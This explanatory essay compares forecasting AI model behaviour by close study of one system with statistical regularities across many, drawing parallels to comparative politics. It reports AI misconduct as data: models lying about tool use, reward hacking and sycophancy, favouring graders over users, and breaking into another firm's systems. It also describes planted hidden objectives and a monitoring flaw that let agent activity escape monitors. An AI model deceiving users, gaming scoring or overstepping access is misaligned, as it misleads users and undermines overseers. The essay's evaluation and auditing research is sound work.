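# Predicting how an AI system will behave: close study of one system or regularities across many

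## The two approaches and how their forecasts are scored

Before a company releases a new AI model, a trained system such as those behind ChatGPT, someone has to judge how it will behave. The company that trains a model is its developer, and deployment is when people start using the model for real work. Developers and outside researchers prepare for deployment with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations mostly measure propensity, meaning how often a model does something when it could. For example, any capable language model can write a false account of its own work, but whether it does so once in five hundred replies or once in a million bears directly on the decision to release it.

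There are two main ways to predict a model's propensity. Close study uses detailed knowledge of that model's training, internals and behavior in realistic use. The other approach uses cross-model regularities, which are statistical patterns that hold across many models. Political scientists have argued over the same choice for decades, with specialists in single countries on one side and builders of cross-national models on the other. These statistical models use data from many countries to forecast events in any of them.

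### One question, answered both ways

A forecaster might ask whether a new model will deceive users about its tool use more often than its predecessor did. Language models can search the web or run code through tools, and they sometimes report a search they never made or a result the tool never returned. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked this behaviour at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under the label "lying about tools". They found it in 65 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT conversations, and they wanted to predict the rate for its successor, GPT-5.4.

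Their method, a form of close study, began with a random sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off just before a reply and had GPT-5.4 write that reply instead. Another model, working from fixed instructions, graded the new replies, and the share it flagged, 198.2 per 100,000, was the forecast. The same grader later flagged 206.8 per 100,000 in real GPT-5.4 traffic. The rate had tripled, and the simulation had predicted nearly all of the increase. The team settled this version of the forecast after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on it had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI has kept the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later release, includes forecasts of this kind for coding work, alongside a deception test built around a broken search tool.

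Close study can be done without counting anything. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read one model's system card and concluded that the model had "a lying problem". Someone with access to the training process might instead ask whether training had rewarded the model for reporting tool results confidently, regardless of whether the tool had worked.

A forecaster who trusts regularities starts from other models. The first step is usually to find a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Williams and colleagues give real-use rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, across successive GPT-5 models. Before GPT-5.4, there were 18 comparisons between a model and its successor, and the rate rose in 8 of them, which puts the chance of an increase at 44%. But hateful replies are a poor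 stand-in for invented search results. A reference class limited to deception would be more relevant but would contain fewer cases, so its estimate would be less reliable. A base rate of increases also doesn't show how large the next increase will be, such as whether the rate is about to triple.

Correlations between behaviours offer a second route. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models scoring high in one category, such as honesty, tended to score high in the others. If that holds for the new model, its results on quite different tests should shift the forecast for tool deception, though it is unclear by how much. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.107 across 33 alignment evaluations. That is more than chance would produce,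 but two tests with that correlation share about 1% of their variance.

A regularity can also take the form of an equation. To compare with their own simulation, Williams and colleagues used data from three earlier GPT-5 models. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of a model's failure rate on a set of hard test prompts to the logarithm of its failure rate in real use. They then used GPT-5.4's test result to predict its failure rate in real use. The hard prompts covered only disallowed content, so the equation cannot be used to answer the question about tools.

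The crudest forecast is the no-change baseline, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one observed. For lying about tools, it gives 65, which is too low by a factor of 3.2. It takes no effort to produce, so a method that cannot beat it has not justified the extra work.

### What makes a forecast good

One successful forecast is weak evidence that a method works. In the same exercise, the team also forecast "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 had done this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the no-change baseline was again too low by a factor of 3.2. Judging a method fairly therefore requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

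Probability forecasts are judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% will happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

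Suppose four new models come out. The first two deceive users about tools more often than their predecessors did, and the last two do not.

- Forecaster A says 50% each time: (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.25.
- Forecaster B says 80%, 80%, 20%, 20%: (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.04.

A is perfectly calibrated, since the events it put at 50% happened half the time, but it has no discrimination. B separates the cases completely but is somewhat too cautious, because the events it put at 80% happened every time. A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed at that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. A's score is therefore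 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and B's is 0.04 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.04.

A is in the same position as anyone who relies on a base rate alone. If the reference class is well chosen, such a forecaster will be well calibrated but unable to tell which members of the class are dangerous. Close study is meant to provide that ability, called discrimination, but it can worsen calibration if the details of the case make the forecaster overconfident.

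Forecasts of a rate, such as 198 per 100,000, need a slightly different scoring rule. Williams and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true rate. Their simulation beat the no-change baseline on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. This is largely because a gain on lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by a loss on fabricated facts, where the simulation predicted 127 per 100,000 but the rate rose from 268 to 322. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation beat the baseline on 8. That result makes the simulation look better than it is, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and the no-change baseline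 is certain to be badly off on those that do.

Scoring also requires a consistent method of measurement. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 system card that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation pipeline.

Few evaluators make forecasts that can be scored. Chan (2024), in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed requiring them to do so through a "prediction evaluation". An evaluator receives the results of some tests on a model and must predict the results of further tests without running them, and a judge then grades the predictions. Chan reasons that someone who cannot predict the next batch of tests probably cannot predict real-world behaviour either. A regulator could demand more testing from a developer whose yes-or-no predictions are only about 50% correct. Chan suggests comparing evaluators with a control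 group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the amount of computation used to train it.

Chan also raises the main objection: an evaluator in doubt could simply run more tests and skip the predictions. That works for behaviour that tests can reveal, but less well for behaviour that appears only after release, where a record of past forecasts would be most valuable. The OpenAI exercise comes close to Chan's idea and improves on it by checking forecasts against real use. But the developer made the forecasts, ran the grader and had sole access to the traffic.

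### The dispute in comparative politics

Area studies is the study of a country or region through its languages, history and culture. Its university centres bring together historians, anthropologists and political scientists, and many grew out of colonial administration or the Cold War. Comparative politics, the branch of political science that studies politics within countries, has long drawn on this work, though comparativists have never quite agreed on its worth. Roberts's *Consensus and dissensus in comparative politics* describes two poles, with scholars at one end wanting simple general models they can test with numbers and those at the other wanting a rounded understanding of individual polities.

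The quarrel among political scientists became bitter in the 1990s. Thomas Pepinsky recalls it in *Area Studies and Comparative Politics* as a contest between country specialists, who favoured qualitative methods, and advocates of rational choice theory, who favoured mathematical models of people pursuing their goals. The specialists argued that general theories missed what mattered in each place, while their opponents argued that knowledge of one place was not yet science. Young researchers felt pressure to pick a side. Pepinsky's *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics* quotes the methodologist Gary King, who wrote in 1996 that scientists should try to show that "context makes no difference whatsoever".

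Gans-Morse, Gingerich and Pepinsky, in *Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies* (2025), analysed roughly 4,500 articles that leading journals published between 1980 and 2020, and surveyed members of the American Political Science Association in 2022 and 2023. They found that the field had moved from cross-national datasets towards studies of particular countries and regions, from theory towards empirical work, from whole political systems towards smaller units, and from description towards causal inference, the attempt to establish what produced an outcome. Older members of the field generally believed that area studies had lost, which the publication record doesn't clearly support. The three researchers now consider area studies and political science increasingly compatible, though they warn that area studies itself is fragile.

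This doesn't show that close study produces better forecasts, because journal articles reflect what scholars find worth publishing. A careful experiment in one country can establish why something happened there without improving anyone's forecast of what will happen next. Pepinsky also notes that quantitative research has displaced qualitative research in the field, even as interest in particular countries has grown.

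### Whose data, and how to combine them

That last development is hard to describe in the terms of the 1990s debate, which treated two choices as one. Forecasters choose whether to use data from one case or many, and whether to combine the data by judgement or by formula. Country specialists mostly applied judgement to one case, and their opponents mostly applied formulas to many, but the other pairings are also common. *Comparative Area Studies* (2020) describes political scientists who run sophisticated experiments within single countries, and others who compare a modest number of cases across regions.

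| | Judgement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Politics: a country specialist weighs interviews and the local press, then estimates whether the government will last the year. AI: Mowshowitz reads the system card of GPT-5.6 and concludes that the model has a lying problem. | Politics: an analyst calculates from an experiment in one country how its voters will respond to a policy. AI: Williams and colleagues have GPT-5.4 answer old conversations and count the deceptive replies. |
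| Many cases | Politics: a scholar compares a few countries from different regions and draws a lesson for another. AI: members of Chan's control group, who know only a model's size and training computation, guess from how similar models behaved. | Politics: a statistical model uses a global dataset to give each country a risk of instability. AI: an equation based on three earlier GPT-5 models turns a test result into a predicted rate in real use. |

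Methods often combine the two approaches. The OpenAI simulation runs the new model itself but uses its predecessor's conversations, and the equation can't produce a number without the new model's own test result.

The distinction matters most when interpreting evidence. Suppose a statistical model of 150 countries forecasts better than country specialists. The two differed in both their data and how they combined it, so the result does not show which difference mattered. Perhaps the specialists had better information but weighed it inconsistently, in which case a simple scoring rule applied to their own notes might have beaten the model. Comparing judgement with a formula is therefore not enough to establish whether one case or many is the better source of information.

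To answer that, a researcher has to hold the method of combination fixed and change only the data. Williams and colleagues came close to this by comparing their simulation with the equation, since both are formulas. The simulation scored better for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. But they do not count the result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the equation's estimates after seeing the outcomes. Three models from one developer are also a very small sample of "many cases".

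## The case for close study of the one system

The country specialists of the 1990s argued that more data does little to help a forecaster who misreads it. Chalmers Johnson, a political scientist who worked on Japan, made his name with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of the ministry that guided Japanese industry. Johnson credited much of the country's growth to career officials, who in this account held the real power while elected politicians were largely figureheads. In 1994 Johnson and E. B. Keehn published *A Disaster in the Making*, an attack on rational choice theory in Asian studies. One of its targets was *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993), in which Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth argued instead that the officials served the ruling party.

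Both sides accepted that officials drafted most legislation and that politicians seldom overruled them. Johnson took this as a sign of the officials' power. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth answered that a party has no need to overrule officials who already do what it wants. Counting how often ministers overrule officials would produce the same low number either way. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs to know who controlled promotions and what happened when party and ministry disagreed, which requires knowledge of Japanese, archival work and many interviews. Johnson complained that the theorists had imported American assumptions instead of doing this work. That was a little unfair, since Ramseyer and Rosenbluth also argued from details of Japanese careers, so both sides needed close study to make their case.

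Later defenders of area studies turned this complaint into a more general argument about comparison. Richard Locke and Kathleen Thelen pointed out in 1995 that the same workplace change can mean different things to unions in different countries. Reorganising factory jobs threatened German unions much less than American unions, whose power rested on detailed job classifications. A study that used a single "job reorganisation" variable would treat the two cases as equivalent.

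The same outcome can also have different causes in different cases, and averaging across cases can hide them all. Suppose street protests raise the risk of a government falling by ten percentage points in half of all countries and lower it by ten in the other half, where they rally the government's supporters. A model fitted to every country will put the effect of protest at zero, which is wrong for every country. A statistician can fix this by adding a variable that separates the two groups, but someone has to know the countries well enough to suggest it. Each added variable also leaves fewer cases for each estimate.

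Sometimes the decisive fact isn't in the dataset. Eva Bellin, a specialist on the Middle East, argued in 2012 that the outcome of the previous year's Arab uprisings had depended on whether armies would shoot at crowds. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt held back, while those of Bahrain and Syria fired. Bellin attributed part of the difference to recruitment, because officers from the ruler's own sect had more to lose if the ruler fell. Figures for army size and military spending don't show how officers were recruited. But Bellin was writing after the events. Gregory Gause, another specialist, admitted in 2011 that experts on the region had misjudged the armies, and how well specialists forecast events is a separate question from how well they explain them.

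### Process tracing

Specialists can test their explanations through process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of how an outcome came about. They list rival explanations, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces in documents, interviews and the order of events.

Traces differ in how much they prove. Methodologists call a trace that must exist if an explanation is true a "hoop test", and its absence rules the explanation out. A "smoking gun" is a trace that would be very unlikely under any rival explanation. Finding one strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find one proves little, because such traces are usually missing even when the explanation is true.

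The same reasoning works for an AI model. Suppose a new model lies about its searches more than its predecessor did, and an investigator suspects that training rewarded confident reports. A rival explanation is that the new model searches more often, giving it more chances to lie. The training explanation passes the hoop test only if the new model lies more often per search. If it doesn't, the training explanation is wrong, or at least unnecessary.

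A smoking gun might be an automated grader, used in training, that gave full marks to replies containing invented results. Say the investigator starts out 40% confident in the training explanation. They think there is a 20% chance of finding such a grader if the explanation is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

- If the grader turns up: (0.4 × 0.20) / (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 93%.
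- If it doesn't: (0.4 × 0.80) / (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 35%.

The calculation is only as reliable as the 20% and the 1%, which are judgements. An investigator who already knows the outcome can decide that a favoured explanation predicted almost any discovery. The usual remedy is to write down what each explanation predicts before looking. Developers can, at least in principle, do better by going back to a copy of the model saved before the suspect stage of training, repairing the grader, training again and seeing whether the lying stops. A historian cannot rerun the Egyptian uprising with a different army. But retraining is expensive, and a correct explanation of the last model can be used to forecast the next one's behaviour only if someone knows whether the same grader is still in use.

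### Why the finished model may not be enough

The developer holds that kind of knowledge. Most outside evaluators have worked with a finished or nearly finished model, and they can learn a lot by sending it prompts and reading its replies. But a model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) and the tools it can use. A tester who leaves out the tools is studying a different system from the one people will use. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI notes that many earlier tests treated models as chatbots that answer a question, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps.

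Training history matters because two models can behave equally well in a test for different reasons. One may have learned to follow instructions and the other to do what graders reward, and they may behave differently when nobody is grading. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, has seen evidence of this problem. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. As that stage went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. Someone who can examine a model at several points in training can watch this happen instead of having to guess from the final version.

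Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds three objections to testing only the final version. Developers use models internally long before release, so some harm may occur before the test. Many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

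A flaw in the monitoring software at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the point about procedures. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, and the software has to attribute activity to the right source before the monitors can check it. An outside evaluator working on site found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify agents' activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. Prompting the model from outside would not have exposed the flaw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator's organisation considered it "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

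### Embedded evaluators

That discovery came from the first trial of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring to find its weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models broke into another firm's systems.

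Charnock and colleagues argue that such visits should become regular practice. An evaluator on site can question the people who built a system, compare their answers with its behavior, and ask for more data when something looks odd. At OpenAI, the visitors asked how the company had assembled the transcripts they were reading and requested a fuller set. Working on company machines on site is also safer than accessing a secret model over the internet. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering how internal agents are monitored, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models.

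In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then did the same for OpenAI. Within days, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories that set out five conditions for making the arrangement credible. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provided the first full set of terms to compare with those conditions. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are to spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

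| Condition in the open letter | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep editorial control. | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report. OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. |
| Developers host several organisations with different expertise. | OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors. |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, apart from a few protected kinds of information. | Transluce can publish the terms and any requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. |
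| Developers cannot retaliate, and evaluators have secure funding. | The announcement lists no such protection, but Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report. |
| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar work. | Transluce gets a handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected evaluations. OpenAI decides on any further requests. |

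The last row matches the letter least closely. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of what Altman had pledged.

Apollo has a larger pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months. They are to study whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether evaluations can elicit such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. These questions are much closer to a forecaster's than those in METR's visit to Anthropic, which tested the company's monitoring rather than the model's propensities. But according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access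 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion.

This dependence on the developer is the approach's most serious weakness. A country specialist who is denied a visa can still read the newspapers and interview exiles, but an embedded evaluator has few other sources. Even a cooperative developer shapes the findings through what it makes available. In the OpenAI incident, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore them. The right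 to publish refusals lets readers see where the evidence stops, but evaluators still have to work without the missing evidence.

Outside evaluation that depends on the developer is still better than leaving the developer as the only one who knows about the system. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have long worked on the premises of the organisations they inspect, but the law gives them access. AI developers host evaluators voluntarily, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes participating developers to embarrassment and legal risk while shielding those that refuse.

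Close study also makes practical demands on developers, who have to vet the visitors, supply equipment and set aside staff to answer questions. They worry that evaluators will take trade secrets with them. To reduce that risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Few organisations can do this work, and anyone who spends four months at one developer can't test other companies' models during that time. Close study of one system always ties up evaluators in this way, and more of them are needed as the number of systems to study grows.

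Close study also makes comparison difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that results are hard to compare because assessors design their studies differently and lack technical standards. Embedding evaluators in companies could make this worse. If an evaluator finds deception at one company and none at another, the second company may have a more honest model, or it may have shown the evaluator less. Apollo Research sees a partial answer in having the same outside specialists work with many developers. A developer will always know more about its own training runs, but an outside group can build up expertise in scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, and apply it at each company. The group would also learn about many models this way.

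### Does deeper access help?

These arguments assume that a closer look at a model reveals things a more distant look would miss. Researchers can test that assumption by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access, none of which knew the objective, searched for it with various auditing tools, and three found it. So a well-equipped team can uncover a concealed objective. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and the organisers can't repeat the game with people who know the answer.

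In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got round this by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it, which made 56 models. The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the planted behaviour was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools to measure what each tool added.

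The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The tools that helped most did not examine the model's internals. With the best of them, a second AI wrote many varied openings, the model continued each as raw text without the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with more robust training against confession they slightly reduced its success. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut success to 22.3% overall, as models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those false confessions.

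This counts against the idea that evaluators mainly need to see a model's internals. It is weaker evidence about embedded evaluators, because none of the tools gave the investigator the model's training data or access to the people who trained it. Even the best method requires more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows. The investigator's ability may also have limited the results. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The internal tools picked up features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

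Finding a behaviour is still not the same as predicting when it will appear. For that, knowledge of internals has a better result to its credit. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly after they had changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One task asks whether an item's price falls between two bounds, and earlier research had already worked out how models solve it: they compare the price with each bound and combine the results. Their most successful method checks whether the model is still doing this when it meets an unfamiliar prompt:

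1. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt and record the part of its internal activity that represents one of the comparisons.
2. Run it on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, but overwrite the same part of its activity with the recorded values.
3. Check whether the answer comes out as the known mechanism predicts.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The share of predicted answers is the score, and a high score suggests that the model has answered the unfamiliar prompt correctly.

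The obvious alternative is to use the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Huang and colleagues compared methods by taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measuring how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On this measure of discrimination, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When they replaced the dollar sign in the price task with a lira sign, the best version of the confidence measure scored 0.63 and their method scored 0.86. Their method scored highest on eight of the ten altered tasks.

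The new method's advantage over confidence was largest where researchers understood the mechanism best. On a task that involves identifying which person in a sentence receives something, the new method scored 0.997 after a change of language, against 0.77 for confidence. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers know little about how the model reaches its answers, the lead shrank to 0.81 against 0.77 when the team added distracting text, and confidence did slightly better on the unaltered questions. Confidence did clearly better on an instruction-following task with lengthened prompts, scoring 0.93 against 0.86.

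This is about as much support for close study as a small experiment could provide. A specialist claims that someone who knows the mechanism can still predict a model's behavior when surface conditions change, and here that was mostly true. But Huang and colleagues predicted mistakes rather than misconduct, and they had to see the unfamiliar prompt before they could predict anything about it. To forecast how often a model will lie about its searches, someone would need to understand the mechanism behind the lying as fully as researchers understand the price task, and know which situations users will create.

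Much of what people learn from close study is vaguer than this. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. Before the release, some testers who had spent time with the updated model felt uneasy about its behaviour, but the company's metrics looked favourable and it went ahead.

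The testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't show, which specialists say happens when the decisive fact isn't in the dataset. But this episode alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have trusted them. It is famous because their unease turned out to be justified, and an update that worried testers and then caused no trouble would not have made the news. If the same people had been uneasy about most earlier updates too, the company had some reason to discount their unease. To know how much weight to give it this time, OpenAI would have needed a record of their past judgements, including the false alarms.

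## The case for regularities across many systems

Country specialists have the same problem as the testers. Someone who has followed one country for thirty years may know it very well but have seen hardly any crises there, so they have had few chances to learn which warning signs matter. Generalists prefer to know a few things about many countries.

Suppose the average risk of a coup is 1% per country per year. A specialist studying a country with that risk has a 74% chance of seeing no coup in thirty years. Thirty years without a coup is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since a country with a 9% annual risk would still have about a one in seventeen chance of the same result. A dataset covering 150 countries over thirty years would include about 45 coups, enough to start comparing the run-up to a coup with ordinary times.

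A single case also can't show which of its features produced the outcome. Suppose the country that had the coup was poor, newly independent and ethnically divided, with an unpaid army and collapsing export prices. Any of the five could have been the cause, and so could any of the 26 combinations of two or more. Another poor country with an unpaid army and no coup would start to narrow the list. Specialists can reply that process tracing narrows it too, for example by uncovering the plotters' letters about their pay, but those letters explain only one coup. A forecaster also needs to know how often unpaid armies don't stage coups, which only other cases can show.

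### Replacing names with variables

Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune gave the generalist position its classic statement in *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970). They wanted researchers to replace the names of countries with the names of variables. For example, more people vote in Belgium than in Switzerland because Belgium makes voting compulsory. An explanation based on compulsory voting doesn't need to mention Belgium, and it also covers Australia. If researchers can't remove a country's name from an explanation, they are still missing a variable. Przeworski and Teune also saw value in comparing systems that differ in almost every respect. If education raises turnout in all of them, their differences probably don't matter much to that relationship.

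Robert Bates, who knew area studies firsthand from fieldwork in Zambia and Kenya, brought this ambition into the 1990s dispute over the field. In 1996, as president of the comparative politics section of the American Political Science Association, he wrote that the academy had come to see area studies as failing to produce scientific knowledge. He still saw a use for local knowledge. Researchers would use theories of bargaining and collective action to decide what to look for, and people who knew the place would supply the facts to test those theories. Johnson's complaint about imported American assumptions applies to this arrangement too.

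Bruce Bueno de Mesquita builds mathematical models of political bargaining and rejects the belief that area expertise is enough to anticipate the future. A passage quoted in The Dish's *The Science Of Prediction* calls that belief "just plain false", citing Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasts, and recommends applying the same explicit logic repeatedly to related problems. This argument mostly supports formulas over judgement and bears less on whether to study one case or many. Bueno de Mesquita's models also depend on country experts to estimate what each political actor wants and how much influence they have.

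Jay Ulfelder, who spent years on statistical forecasts of political instability, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. The Dish's *The Limits Of Local Knowledge* quotes his view that deep knowledge of specific cases is "overrated" for forecasting rare political crises, and that some distance and a lot of comparison may help more. The claim is limited to rare events, of which a single country offers few examples. A specialist can still learn from one country how its parliament usually votes on budgets, because it votes on one every year.

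The same reasoning applies to AI models. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but an outsider comparing only those two models could not have told which of the many changes between them was responsible. There are hundreds of other models to compare, however. A generalist would like to describe GPT-5.4 by a handful of measurements, then use how other models behaved to predict what it will do.

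### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that relates the resources used to train a model to its performance. Researchers usually fit one to a single model family, which is a set of models that a developer has built in several sizes from much the same recipe. In a typical version, the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the training computation rises. However, a family often has only three to five sizes, and each family has its own line.

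Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to get it out. They proposed that all families draw on the same few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests, known as benchmarks. The main table had 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things.
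2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture how the models differ. The first combination was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers could stand in for eight.
3. Choose a new task and fit an S-shaped curve to the results of weaker models: success rate = σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a). Here S₁ to S₃ are a model's three ability numbers, the fitting procedure chooses a and the b's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
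4. Insert the ability numbers of a stronger model to predict its success rate.

The shape of the curve explains why progress can look sudden. On a hypothetical task that depends on a single ability, S, with a success rate of σ(2S − 3), models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would score about 5%, 27% and 73%. The ability rises in equal steps, but someone who saw only the scores might think the last model had made an unexpected leap. At the time, researchers were arguing about whether anyone could predict such "emergent" abilities from smaller models.

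Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting their curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, their predictions were much more accurate than ones based on training computation. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models, and the predictions held up well. This second test is better evidence than the first because nobody can adjust an equation to fit models that don't exist yet. They also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, but each of the agent tests held back only one or two models.

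Later work supports the idea behind observational laws more than the details of the original method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that observational laws predict better than laws based on computation or model size, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes computation-based laws as much noisier for practical tasks than for the training objective. But the original method needs a nearly complete table of scores, and developers choose which results to publish. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a public table with 76.7% of its entries missing. Its method, BenchPress, outperformed the observational laws there, possibly because it uses every score that a model has. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some earlier benchmark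 laws overlook systematic differences between model families, which suggests that predictions still depend partly on which family a model belongs to.

Capability shows regular patterns even when little is known about each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts models and benchmarks from different periods on a single scale. Estimated capability on that scale rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation used no dates.

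### Predicting success on a single question

Average scores over whole benchmarks are easier to predict than the details of a model's performance. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), David Owen found in 2024 that training computation could predict a model's overall score on a large collection of tasks but not its score on individual ones. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job needs even more detail, such as which fifth of the questions a model that scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark will get wrong.

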